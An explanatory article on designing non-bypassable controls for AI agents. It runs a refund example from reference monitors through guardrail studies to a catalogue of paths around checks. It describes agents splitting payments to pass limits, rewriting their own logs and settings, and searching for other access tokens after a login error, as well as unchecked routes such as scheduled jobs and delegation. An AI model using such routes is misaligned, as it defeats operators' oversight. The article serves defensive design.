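# Governance controls that AI systems cannot bypass, and what systems should do when required conditions are not met

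## What it means for a control to be non-bypassable

A control is non-bypassable if no action of the kind it governs can take effect without passing it. Computer security researchers developed the idea in the early 1970s for computers shared by many people. It now matters for AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools. Companies let agents pay out money, send messages and delete files, and set rules for what the agents may do.

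Suppose a company's customer-service agent may not refund more than 500 euros unless the company has verified the customer's identity and a manager has approved the payment. A large refund is a consequential action, meaning one that is costly, affects people's rights or safety, or is hard to undo. Verification and approval are mandatory conditions, which must be met before the action may take effect, however large its expected benefit. Even if everything in the conversation suggests that the customer is honest and that a quick refund would keep her business, the agent may not pay without both.

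### How a decision becomes a payment

A language model takes in a sequence of text and outputs probabilities for what comes next. As Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ring-0 by Default*, the model has no side effects on its own. The program around it, called the harness, turns its output into actions. Suppose the model has processed a complaint and produces a tool call, which is a request that the harness run a particular function. In this case, it requests the refund function, with an order number and an amount of 800 euros. The harness passes the request to the company's payment system, which instructs the bank, and the customer's balance goes up. That change outside the agent is the effect. The harness then returns the result to the model as text, and the model chooses the next step.

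*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes a typical run in which such an agent retrieves a support ticket, looks up the account, drafts a reply, compares the draft with a policy and sends it. The order of these steps is not fixed in advance, and the agent may take different steps when it runs the same task again, so the company cannot just approve its plan once. The company has to place the refund rule somewhere on the route from model to harness to payment system, and its placement determines how strongly the rule constrains the agent.

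### The same rule as an instruction, a log and a check

The easiest place to put a rule is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness gives the model along with each conversation. The company adds a sentence forbidding refunds above 500 euros without verified identity and a manager's approval. The model will usually comply, but as Kaptein and colleagues put it, such a sentence only makes violations less likely; no mechanism stops the action if the model produces the tool call anyway. The model may overlook the sentence or misread it. A customer may also write in the ticket that a manager has already approved everything, and the model receives that claim in the same stream of text as the rule. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, extend the point to training, which can make compliance more likely but can't guarantee it. The sentence is still worth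 including because it reduces the number of forbidden refunds the agent attempts.

A second approach, detection, is to record every refund and have someone read the record the next morning. The reviewer finds the 800 euros, but the company may not get them back. Some effects can't be reversed at all, such as an email that discloses a customer's data. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder compared detection to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief gets the papers but leaves damage that the owner will notice. They added that computer systems seldom relied on this approach, because a clever intruder can repair the logical damage, including the records. The same worry applies to agents. Of the three widely used coding agents that Li and colleagues tested, two (Claude Code and Codex CLI) could rewrite their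 own transcripts in the permission mode called "bypass". A company that relies on a log therefore needs one that the agent cannot write to.

In the third form, the payment system itself will not pay more than 500 euros until it has found a record from the identity service for this customer and a record from a manager for this refund. It looks up the records and does not rely on the agent's statement that they exist. The agent cannot read either system's passwords or create either record. This component is a check, meaning that it tests whether the conditions for an action are met and can stop the action if they are not. Even if the agent has misread its instructions or been misled by the ticket, the payment system will not pay the 800 euros without both records.

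Only the check prevents the refund, because it runs before the money is sent and can block the payment. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a defence for coding agents, uses the same timing. It intercepts the requests that an agent's tools make to the operating system and evaluates each one before the system executes it, so a denied operation never takes effect. The power to stop an action is separate from timing. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes mediation, in which a component is present and evaluates an action, from enforcement, in which it blocks or changes the action. For example, a program in front of a company's payment system would mediate but not enforce if it evaluated every refund, recorded that an approval was missing, and still let the money go.

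### Anderson's reference monitor

The standard for such checks goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report that James Anderson and a panel of experts wrote for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but its defences at the time kept outsiders away from the machine. The report addressed the harder threat of an authorised user who writes a program to get at data he may not see. An agent similarly has legitimate access to the payment system, and controls have to limit how it uses that access.

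Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a single mechanism that checks every attempt by a "subject" (a user or a program) to use an "object" (a file, a device, another program). It compares each attempt with a list of what that subject may do to that object. The list can be a grid with a row for each subject, a column for each object, and the permitted operations in each cell. In the refund case, the row is the agent, the column is the refund function, and the cell holds the 500-euro limit with its two conditions.

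Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism: it must be tamper-proof, the system must invoke it on every access, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. He then assessed a commercial system of the day, a Honeywell machine running the operating system GCOS III, against all three. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write data on a device, however, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the hardware mechanism did not cover every access. Treating the operating system itself as the mechanism would have failed the third requirement, because it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to verify. On tampering, Anderson pointed to the number of teams that had already broken in.

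Saltzer and Schroeder turned the demand for invocation on every access into a design principle, still called complete mediation, which requires every access to every object to be checked for authority. In the refund example, every payment above 500 euros must go through the check, whichever program requests it. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that the principle covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, and that it requires a reliable way to identify who is making each request. They also treated with suspicion any design that saves time by remembering an earlier decision, because the authority may have changed since.

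That last warning applies to current systems. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) restates the principle for agents and insists on testing each access attempt, not just the first. *AgentBouncer* uses a language model to judge unfamiliar requests, but it stores the model's decisions and reuses them for the rest of the run. It can also extend a permission from one resource to everything under the same parent, such as from a file to its whole folder. This is probably reasonable for an agent that repeatedly opens the same source file. It would be a mistake for refunds, where a manager's approval of one payment should not carry over to the next. The policy language for agents in *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) is stricter. An approval can cover one exact call, and the monitor uses it up before the tool runs, so the agent needs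 a new approval if the call fails.

Their other relevant principle is fail-safe defaults, which means a system should grant access only when a rule permits it. If the company forgets an entry in a list of permitted actions, someone gets a wrong refusal and complains, and the company corrects the list. If it forgets an entry in a list of prohibited actions, a forbidden action goes through and perhaps nobody notices. So when the company adds a new kind of payment, such as a goodwill credit, and forgets to write a rule for it, the check should block it. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in and insiders may use only in an emergency. When the check itself stops working, as opposed to lacking a rule, engineers say that it fails closed if it blocks actions and fails open if it lets them through.

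In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) judged that some of the principles had become standard in security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation "have failed to thrive". Those two closely resemble Anderson's requirements that the mechanism be small and that it be invoked on every access.

### What goes wrong when one of the demands fails

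Suppose first that the refund check is small and tamper-proof, but a nightly program that retries failed payments goes to the bank directly. That program is an alternate path, a way to produce the same effect without passing the check. If the agent can put a refund in the nightly queue, it can evade the rule. Anderson allowed for such exceptions, but wrote that any program exempt from the mechanism counts as part of the security apparatus and must itself be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. The company may therefore keep its nightly program if it examines that program as closely as the check. Alternate paths are common in deployed agents, where an operation blocked in one tool often succeeds through another. One response is to move the check closer to the outside world. *Kairos* (2026) places its monitor at the host computer's input and output layer, so that events on every channel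 reach it.

Suppose every refund goes through the check, but the 500-euro limit is stored in a settings file that the agent can edit. If the agent changes the limit to 5,000 euros, the check will enforce the new limit. All three coding agents that Li and colleagues tested could write to their own settings files in bypass mode, though the researchers did not show that the programs then adopted the change. Kaptein and colleagues raise the same objection to checks that run inside the agent's own process, since an agent that can write code can in principle write code that bypasses them.

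The requirement people most readily give up is that the control be small enough to analyze completely, because a large, clever check seems better than a small, simple one. Anderson included it because without complete analysis nobody can know whether the mechanism is tamper-proof and covers every access. He argued that even if a team of testers fails to break in, the system's security remains unknown. At the time of his report, no such team was known to have failed.

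The modern version of the oversized check is a second language model, which many production agent harnesses use to review commands before they run (*Tether*, 2026). Such a reviewer can recognise dangers that no short rule describes. But nobody can verify it in Anderson's sense, and it is vulnerable to tampering because the text it judges comes from the agent. In tests by Li and colleagues, Codex CLI's reviewer approved 30 of 30 harmless actions, and Claude Code's approved 14 of the 15 that reached it. The researchers did not try to talk either reviewer into approving a harmful action, so these figures measure only how much legitimate work gets through.

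Several recent designs keep the component that makes the decision small enough to verify formally. *Tether* uses a formally verified policy engine. Ciliberto and colleagues have the agent attach a mathematical proof to each tool call, showing that the call respects an agreed contract. A small program can check the proof, even though finding it may be hard. The monitor of Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues has a core with machine-checked proofs, but these don't cover the Python code that translates policies and passes calls to the core, so the company has to trust that code. Agent systems tend to have a good deal of ordinary, unverified code around the verified part.

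Li and colleagues applied all three demands to eleven defences or families of defences. None of the four that work through the model's input, such as system-prompt rules, fully met any of the demands, though two got partial credit for coverage. All seven that sit outside the model got full marks for coverage and resistance to tampering. Those marks are best read as what an outside check can achieve, because the same researchers found that the checks in deployed products covered some tools but not others. They concluded that placing a check outside the model is necessary but not sufficient.

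### Reaching the check and deciding correctly

Suppose the refund agent tries to give a customer 800 euros without approval. It might use a different tool to issue an 800-euro voucher, which doesn't go through the payment system. Or it might send two refunds of 400 euros, each of which passes the check. Both methods work, but for different reasons. The voucher never reaches the check, while the refunds pass it because its rule doesn't express what the company meant.

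Ciliberto and colleagues keep these apart in their mathematics. That every action reaches the check is an assumption about the surroundings, which they call isolation: the agent can affect the protected system only through calls that the check has let through. Whether the check decides correctly then divides into two further conditions. Write $s$ for the system's records and $w$ for the actual state of the world. Let $\rho(w,s)$ mean that the records describe the world truly, $C(s)$ that the records satisfy the contract, and $\mathrm{Safe}(w)$ that the world is as the parties intended. What they need, for every $w$ and $s$, is

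$$\rho(w,s) \wedge C(s) \implies \mathrm{Safe}(w).$$

They call this implication adequacy. They use fidelity for the requirement that $\rho$ stays true while the system runs. If a clerk uses the manager's password to enter an approval, the record is false and fidelity fails. If the company meant to limit total refunds but the rule limits only the size of each refund, adequacy fails even if all the records are true.

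A rigorous check does not make up for either fault. The monitor of Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues checks that an approval exists and has not been used before, but it cannot determine whether the reviewer judged well or enforce a rule that its policy lacks. In their main example, an agent may send the public part of a report to a recipient, Alice. The first version of the policy required only that the text be classified as public, so the agent could send her unrelated public text even though every message went through the monitor. They fixed this by adding a rule about where the text must come from. Anderson's concept had the same limit from the start because it assumed that the system had correctly identified its users. An impostor who passes the identity test gets the same access as the real user.

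Proving that a check works also doesn't show that every action goes through it. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) presents a gate for agent frameworks and addresses the objection that its guarantee is circular, because it says only that a gate that enforces certain properties enforces those properties. The paper replies that the guarantee depends on every effect going through the gate first, and that whoever deploys the gate must ensure this by other means, such as having the operating system block the tools from connecting to anything on the network except the gate. The refund company likewise has to make sure both that its check works and that every refund goes through it. It could submit a thousand unapproved refunds to the check, see them all rejected, and still not know that the voucher tool bypasses it.

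## Turning a governance rule into a condition that can be checked

A manager might write the refund rule as "Large refunds need a verified customer and a manager's approval." A program cannot test that rule until someone decides whether "large" refers to one payment or to the total refunded for the order, whether yesterday's approval is still valid, and whether a voucher counts as a refund.

### What the test takes into account

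Kaptein and colleagues propose a general form for such tests. They treat each rule, which they call a policy, as a function that control software evaluates before the agent's next action runs:

$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \in [0,1]$$

Here $j$ indexes the policies. $A$ is the agent, together with what the company has registered about it, such as its purpose, owner and risk class. $P_i$ is the path, the steps the agent has completed so far in this task, each with its input and output. $s^*$ is the proposed action, with its type and input but no output yet. $\Sigma$ is a record shared across all the company's agents, for facts that no single agent's path contains. The result is the probability that carrying out $s^*$ would violate policy $j$, which is 0 or 1 for most rules.

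For the refund rule, let $a$ be the proposed amount and $r$ the total that the customer has already received for the same order. Then

$$\pi_{\text{refund}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a + r > 500 \text{ and the identity or approval record is missing} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The amount $a$ comes from $s^*$. If the agent has already paid 400 euros in this conversation, $r$ comes from $P_i$. If a different agent paid the first 400 euros in another conversation with the same customer, only $\Sigma$ contains that payment.

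The paper's example of a rule that needs $\Sigma$ is a bank's ban on sharing information between its advisory and trading sides. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent stays within its permissions, so the violation shows only when the software compares what both have done. Another policy gives an outgoing email a higher score the more sensitive the data the agent has already read. The software can keep a few running values for this, such as the highest sensitivity so far and whether an approval has occurred, instead of rereading the whole path.

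Small choices in these definitions can change what an agent is allowed to do. One example policy blocks a high-risk agent's external actions if no human approval appears in the path. Taken literally, this policy would allow every external action that follows a single approval, so a company would have to tie each approval to a particular action. The paper also lists a working-hours restriction among the rules that software can check before a task starts. If that were the only check, an agent that started just before closing time could keep paying refunds after hours.

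Ordinary access control is a narrow case of the same function. It looks up whether this agent may perform this type of action and ignores everything else:

$$\pi_{\text{access}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the type of } s^* \text{ is on the list for } A \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Such a list cannot distinguish a refund of 80 euros from one of 800, or an email sent before the agent read confidential data from one sent afterwards. Anderson's grid can express more than such a list if its cells hold limits and conditions. An instruction in the system prompt is not an instance of the function, because no component evaluates the action against it.

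Kaptein and colleagues require the function to be deterministic, so that an auditor with the same inputs can recompute every decision. A language model therefore cannot be the policy itself, but its verdict can be a step in the path, and a deterministic policy can require that step.

The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Two of its three authors, Kaptein and Khan, are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that develops a policy engine of this kind, and the paper uses that engine as its reference implementation. Readers can verify which rules the function can express, but the paper has no data on whether agents governed this way cause less harm or finish as much work.

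### Combining several rules

One refund may fall under many policies. Kaptein and colleagues combine the results into a single score for the step:

$$v = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$$

Suppose a refund has a 0.1 probability of violating a rule about unusual amounts and a 0.2 probability of violating a rule about new customers. The formula gives the probability of violating neither as $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$, so $v = 0.28$. The paper describes $v$ as the probability of at least one violation, but the multiplication is correct only if the violations are independent. The true probability is 0.2 if every refund that breaks the first rule also breaks the second, and 0.3 if no refund breaks both.

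The error is small with two rules but grows quickly as rules are added. Twenty rules that each give 0.05 produce a $v$ of about 0.64. If all twenty respond to the same fact, such as a new delivery address, the true probability may be as low as 0.05. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that many low scores can together block an action that no single policy would block. They recommend that a company first run each new policy in a mode that only logs its results. They also report that Kyvvu's scores are meant to indicate severity and have not been calibrated against actual violations, so a score of 0.28 doesn't mean a 28% chance of a violation.

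A failed mandatory condition should not depend on such arithmetic. If the approval is missing, $\pi_{\text{refund}} = 1$, one factor in the product becomes zero, and $v = 1$ whatever the other rules give. So far the formula behaves well. But a separate function then turns $v$ into a response, at thresholds that the organisation chooses. The overall aim is to get as much useful work as possible from all the agents while keeping the expected number of violating tasks within a budget $B$. A budget makes sense for risks that the company is willing to trade against useful work, and a mandatory condition is by definition not one of them. It is safer to test the mandatory conditions $c_1, \dots, c_m$ separately and use the score only for the remaining rules:

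$$\text{allow } s^* \text{ only if } c_1 \wedge c_2 \wedge \dots \wedge c_m \text{ and } v < \theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the highest score the company accepts. A refund without approval fails the approval condition, even if scores elsewhere are low and the budget is unspent.

### What a monitor can enforce

Some rules are beyond a given kind of monitor even if the company states them precisely. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), analysed monitors that observe a program's steps and halt it when the next step would violate a policy. Reference monitors and firewalls are among his examples. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later, and Schneider proved that it can therefore enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. Let $P(\sigma)$ mean that the rule permits the sequence of steps $\sigma$. The rule is a safety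 property if, for every $\sigma$,

$$\neg P(\sigma) \implies \exists i \; \forall \tau : \neg P(\sigma_{\le i}\,\tau)$$

where $\sigma_{\le i}$ is the first $i$ steps of $\sigma$ and $\tau$ is any continuation. In words, every forbidden sequence goes wrong at a definite point, and nothing that happens afterwards can put it right. Without a definite point, the monitor never has grounds to halt the program. If later steps could repair the fault, the monitor would have to halt runs that might have ended well, because any of them might also stop right there with the fault unrepaired.

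"No refund above 500 euros before a manager has approved it" is a safety property. It forbids the unapproved payment, and the monitor can halt the agent just before that happens. The monitor only has to record whether the approval has occurred. Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. Kaptein and colleagues use almost the same rule, about confidential data and external email, to show why agents need new controls. Their argument holds for plain permission lists, but monitors that take history into account existed long before agents.

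A monitor can't enforce the rule "Every refund request is eventually answered" by halting the agent. A request that has waited a month may still be answered tomorrow, so there is no point at which the rule has definitely been broken, and halting the agent would prevent it from answering any more requests. Schneider gives a similar example from commerce. Once a customer has paid, a monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except delivering the service, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop acting altogether.

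Adding a deadline to a rule does not always make it enforceable. "Every request is answered within three days" is a safety property because it has a definite point of failure, but the violation happens because time passes, and a monitor cannot halt time. Schneider noted this problem, and *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) built it into the theory by separating the actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A halting monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation comes about through an action that the monitor can prevent. In the paper's example, a monitor can enforce a ban on logins for three time units after a failure, because it can block the login, but it can't enforce delivery within three time units of a request. The refund company could likewise use a halting monitor to block refunds for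 24 hours after a failed identity test, but not to make sure that customers get their answers on time.

A monitor that can do more than halt a program can enforce more rules. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) models monitors that can also suppress single actions or insert actions of their own. An edit automaton can do both. The paper sets two requirements for useful enforcement. Enforcement is sound if everything the monitor outputs obeys the rule, and transparent if the monitor preserves the meaning of runs that already obeyed it. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a monitor that outputs nothing satisfies it for any rule that an idle program obeys.

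Two years later, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* that edit automata can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Suppose every refund needs a matching entry in the accounts, and the agent always pays first and makes the entry afterwards. The rule is not satisfied after the payment, but the next step can fix that. A monitor that can only halt the agent would have to do so at every payment. An edit automaton can hold the payment back while the agent continues as if it had gone through, then release the payment and the entry together, much as a database handles a transaction.

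The method works if an acceptable run keeps returning to a state in which the rule is satisfied. The researchers show where it fails with a rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. If the program always opens the next resource before closing the last one, every resource gets closed, but at least one is always open. A monitor that waited until none was open would hold the actions back forever. Refund requests overlap in the same way. A company could instead set a deadline and have the monitor send a reply on the third day, but an automatic acknowledgement satisfies the rule only if any message counts as an answer.

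Some actions are also hard for a monitor to suppress or insert. As Ligatti and colleagues explain, a monitor cannot pretend to have sent an email and wait for the reply before deciding whether to send it. It also cannot insert an action that needs a secret key it does not have. A manager's approval should be an action the monitor cannot insert, because otherwise the monitor could supply the approval it is supposed to require.

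All these results assume that the monitor recognises the relevant actions. Schneider warned that the rule "no sending after reading" means what it appears to only if the test for "send" covers every way of sending a message, including those deep inside the system. Similarly, the refund company has to decide whether vouchers, goodwill credits and cancelled invoices count as refunds.

### How many written rules code can test

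Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, studied how many rules for agents ordinary program code can enforce. They call such checks symbolic guardrails, as opposed to neural guardrails, in which another model judges the agent's behaviour. They considered six kinds:

- testing a tool call's arguments and the relevant records before the call runs, for example whether a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it
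- restricting the form of the model's output
- requiring steps in a certain order
- tracking where information flows
- asking the user for confirmation through fixed code
- sending a fixed text in place of one that the model writes

The researchers first reviewed 80 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, for the security and safety of agents. In 61% of them, the designers gave the agent no rules and expected it to use common sense. In another 24%, they gave only broad goals, such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", without explaining what counts as unsafe. So 85% of the benchmarks contained no rule that a program could check. This suggests that people who measure agent safety often haven't specified what they are measuring. It doesn't establish how many company rules are too vague to encode, because the review covered researchers' test sets rather than company policies.

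The researchers then reviewed each rule for three benchmark agents. After leaving out sentences that were not rules for the agent, they judged that code could enforce 42 of 51 requirements for an airline booking agent (τ²-Bench), 17 of 18 for a voice assistant for cars (CAR-bench) and 34 of 57 for a medical records assistant (MedAgentBench), or 74% in total. The MedAgentBench result is weaker evidence about what a hospital would require, because the benchmark had no such policy and language models wrote one for the study.

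Only 5 of the 93 enforceable requirements needed control over the order of steps or the flow of information. This seems to conflict with the claim by Kaptein and colleagues that the violations organisations care about are properties of sequences. The two are partly compatible, because a simple test often looks up a record that contains the relevant history, such as whether the customer has already taken the flight. The three benchmarks also each involve one agent with a limited set of tools. A bank that must keep its advisory and trading agents apart would probably need more rules about order or information flow.

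Finally, Hong and colleagues ran the agents with the guardrails active and with the guardrails only recording what they would have blocked. The system prompt contained the full policy in both cases.

| Benchmark and model | Unguarded runs that broke an enforceable requirement | Tasks completed, unguarded | Tasks completed, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
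| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5, eight specific tools | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5, generic tools | 39% | 64% | 67% |

In 50 further medical tasks, the simulated user tried to manipulate the agent into breaking a rule. Without guardrails, agents broke a requirement in 62% of runs with the specific tools and 78% with the generic ones. Guarded agents broke none of the encoded requirements in any test, but this result follows from the design and was not measured, because the guardrails reject every call that violates a requirement.

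Some of the unguarded figures may be a little high. In τ²-Bench and MedAgentBench, the researchers counted a run as unsafe if the agent could not supply information that the check needed, such as the customer's ID, so some of those runs may have involved no wrong action. The CAR-bench checks needed no additional information, so its 21% is a direct count. The drop from 52% to 20% between GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggests that better models break fewer rules, and newer ones may do better still. One run in five is still a high rate for rules that a few lines of code could have enforced.

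Task completion rose in every comparison, but only the gains on CAR-bench and on MedAgentBench with specific tools were statistically significant, and τ²-Bench had only 50 tasks. The cautious conclusion is that these guardrails did not make the agents less useful. Hong and colleagues suggest, based on records of the runs, that a blocked agent receives an error message identifying the rule it broke and often finds a permitted way to finish the task.

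### "Fair", "appropriate" and measurable stand-ins

Code could not enforce the remaining quarter of the requirements, which concerned the agent's tone, invented information, the order of a conversation, and matters of judgement. For example, one τ²-Bench rule is "Do not proactively offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it". A program cannot reliably recognise an explicit request, so Hong and colleagues offer a substitute that it can test, blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation".

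The stand-in is stricter than the original rule in some cases and looser in others. A customer who writes "I want my money back for the hotel" has asked explicitly but gets nothing. The agent can still bring up compensation unprompted, because the stand-in governs only the tool. Hong and colleagues treat the choice as an engineering trade-off between the effort of implementing a rule and the risk that remains.

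The word "appropriate" raises the same difficulty. Suppose the refund company allows appropriate goodwill credits and encodes this as at most 50 euros per customer per year. A customer whose parcel got lost twice may deserve 80 euros but will not get it, while a customer with no complaint can collect 50 euros every year. Schneider's theory helps to choose between such errors. A test stricter than the intended rule still enforces that rule, but it also blocks some acceptable actions, or in the extreme case all of them. For a mandatory condition, the company should therefore prefer a test that is too strict and have a person review the cases it blocks. For example, it could also require the courier to have confirmed a delivery fault. The company would then pay fewer undeserved credits, but staff would have more requests to read.

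"Fair" is hard to check this way. Fairness often means that two customers with the same complaint get the same answer whatever their nationality, and no single run can show whether that is true. Schneider makes the same point about information flow, relying on a 1994 proof by John McLean. Whether one value influences another depends partly on what would have happened in other possible runs, so a monitor that evaluates one run at a time cannot enforce such a rule exactly. The company can enforce a stricter rule by withholding nationality from the agent, but names, languages and addresses may still reveal it. It can also compare thousands of past decisions, which may expose unfair treatment, but only after customers have experienced it.

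Another option is to keep the vague word and ask a language model or a manager to apply it. In the scheme of Kaptein and colleagues, the judge's verdict becomes a step in the path, and the test requires that verdict to be positive. The software then enforces the condition that a particular judge called the refund fair. That may be the best available substitute for checking fairness directly, and a manager can weigh circumstances that no list anticipates, but the judge can be wrong or open to manipulation.

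Stand-ins also affect what the agent tries next. The error messages that may have helped agents in the study finish their tasks also let an agent learn which version of an action will pass. After the check blocks an 800-euro refund, the agent may ask a manager for approval, or it may try two 400-euro refunds. Kaptein and colleagues warn that constraints can lead agents to act in ways nobody anticipated. Their framework also depends on agents not deliberately planning around the thresholds, an assumption they call fragile. Before enforcing a new test, the company can run it in logging mode on real cases and have someone who knows the rule's purpose review both the refunds it would have blocked and those it would have allowed.

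## How actions reach their effects without passing the check

The refund rule applies to an effect, money leaving the company, but the check governs only the routes that go through it. If nine of the ten ways to pay a customer go through the check, an agent that gets an error message on one of them may try the tenth, so checking nine routes does not enforce nine-tenths of the rule. *Metis* (Yu, 2026), a paper on a control layer for software agents, lists five ways to make the same change: a built-in file tool, a typed command, a plugin, an alias and a remote service. It concludes that a permission gate has to report which routes it covers.

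### Where the routes diverge

The simplest way around the check is another tool with the same effect. The voucher tool is one, and a tool that cancels paid invoices may be another. Companies tend to add such tools one at a time, and whoever adds a later one may not know the refund rule exists.

Code that the agent writes is harder to cover. A check on tool calls evaluates the request to run a program, not what the program does. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to run tests before it commits changes to a code repository. A check can block the commit command if the agent calls it directly, but if the commit is one line in a script that the agent wrote earlier, the check receives only a request to run the script. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one response, in which a second language model reads back through the session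 to find what the script contains. This works to the extent that a reader can predict what the code will do from its text.

With a second set of credentials, an agent can appear to be someone else. If the agent finds an accountant's password in a settings file and uses it, the payment system looks up the accountant's row in Anderson's grid, which may have no limit. With the company's own key to the bank, the agent would not need the payment system. Anthropic reports an internal case in which an agent hit a login error during a task and began searching the machine for other access tokens instead of asking for permission.

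An agent may also delegate the work to a second agent. If the second agent has its own tools and permissions, the first agent's limits may not apply to it. Even if the same check covers both agents, every task looks fully authorised after the handover, as Anthropic points out, because the second agent receives the first agent's instruction where a user's request would normally appear. Anthropic therefore has its reviewing model examine the task when it is delegated, while it is still recognisable as the first agent's choice. In Yu's system, the second agent gets a copy of the first one's permission gate and a shorter list of tools, but both agents run on the same machine and may share network access.

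A scheduled action takes effect some time after it is requested. For example, an agent may submit a job that runs at midnight under the scheduler's own identity. If the check happens only when the agent submits the job, the job can still run after a manager has withdrawn approval.

The last route goes through people. An employee with access to the payment system's administrator console can issue a refund by hand or raise the limit, and an agent can ask the employee to do so. The company may want some staff to have this access. If it authorises and records each use, that use is an override, a permitted exception to the check. Without the record, the employee's access is another alternate path, which controls on the agent's software do not cover.

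### Fifteen paths and eight placements

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) presents a tool for measuring how many of the software paths a control covers. The paper lists 15 paths from the harness to an effect and eight placements for a control, the first of which is no control.

Three placements use a gateway, a program between the harness and its tool servers (separate programs that offer tools to the agent). The basic gateway handles calls over HTTP, the protocol of the web. A second version adds a block on direct network connections, and a third also routes calls to local tool servers through the gateway. Three more placements are the harness's own permission system, that system plus a gateway, and a policy engine inside the harness process. The eighth is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs must call to open a file, start another program or use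 the network.

Toyoda and colleagues call an action *checked* if its route crosses the control, whatever the control then decides. They call it *prevented* if a mechanism outside the policy blocks the route, such as a firewall that refuses all direct connections, and *bypassed* if the route crosses no control and nothing blocks it. The table shows the outcomes they derived for three of the placements. "Depends" means the outcome varies with how the company has connected the parts.

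| Path | Fullest gateway | Harness permissions | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that changes only the harness's own memory | bypassed | checked | bypassed |
| File or network operation issued directly by the harness process | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
| Program that the harness starts and waits for | bypassed | checked | checked |
| Direct network connection | prevented | bypassed | checked |
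| Request through a local helper program | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
| Call to a tool server over HTTP | checked | checked | checked |
| Call to a local tool server through input and output pipes | checked | checked | checked |
| Call to a local tool server over another local channel | checked | checked | checked |
| Tool that itself calls a tool server | depends | bypassed | checked |
| Task delegated to another agent | depends | depends | checked |
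| Job handed to a scheduler or similar service | bypassed | bypassed | depends |
| Program that keeps running after the tool call ends | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
| Model output that the harness acts on without a tool call | depends | bypassed | checked |
| Request to a tool server other than a tool call | depends | bypassed | checked |
| Request from a tool server back to the harness | bypassed | bypassed | checked |

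Five paths bypass every control placed above the kernel: direct operations by the harness process, local helpers, scheduled jobs, programs that outlive their tool call, and requests from a tool server back to the harness. Combining those controls doesn't help. For example, a company that puts a gateway in front of a harness with its own permission system learns more about each tool call but still has no check on these five paths. A control in the kernel could in principle check 13 of the 15 paths. It misses tools that only change the harness's memory, because they don't need the kernel.

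One of the five paths, direct operations, is less clear-cut than it appears in the table. Toyoda and colleagues' example is the tools that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses to read and edit files. But according to Anthropic, Claude Code sends file operations outside the project folder to its reviewing model. A harness can evidently check its own file tools if its developers build it to, so the gap on this path seems to come partly from how a particular harness works.

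### What the runs measured

The researchers tested the derived outcomes by running 15 actions under each placement. These actions do not correspond one to one to the 15 paths. Seven were tool calls, and the other eight wrote files, started programs, opened network connections or accessed stored credentials. The harness replayed them from a fixed script, with no language model involved, so every run attempted the same actions.

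A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened on the machine, and the researchers checked the control's own log against that record. If the log reported a blocked action but the sensor recorded its effect, the block had failed. Before each run, the control had to block a test action that its policy forbade, because a control that was still starting up would otherwise have looked like one that missed everything.

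The harness's permission system and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect without any evaluation. The kernel-level control, ActPlane by Zheng and colleagues, checked seven of those eight actions and blocked one of them. It missed the eighth, a network message, and all seven tool calls. Nobody ran the two arrangements together, but on these figures the pair would have checked 14 of the 15 actions.

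The gap between 13 of 15 paths in theory and 7 of 15 actions in practice comes mainly from the limited coverage of ActPlane's hooks, the points in the kernel where it attaches its tests. A kernel control checks an operation only if one of its hooks covers it. ActPlane also loaded on only one of the three kernel versions the researchers report trying. A buyer should therefore ask what a product's hooks cover and whether it runs on the company's machines, rather than rely on its being in the kernel.

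The runs matched the derived outcomes for the actions they included, but those actions used only four of the 15 paths. Of the five paths that bypass everything above the kernel, the runs tested only direct operations by the harness. The results for the other four come from analysis alone. The derived table also marks a tool that calls a tool server as "depends" under a gateway alone, but as bypassed when the company adds that gateway to the harness's permissions. Adding a control should not reduce coverage, so at least one of these entries looks wrong, though this does not affect the finding about the five paths.

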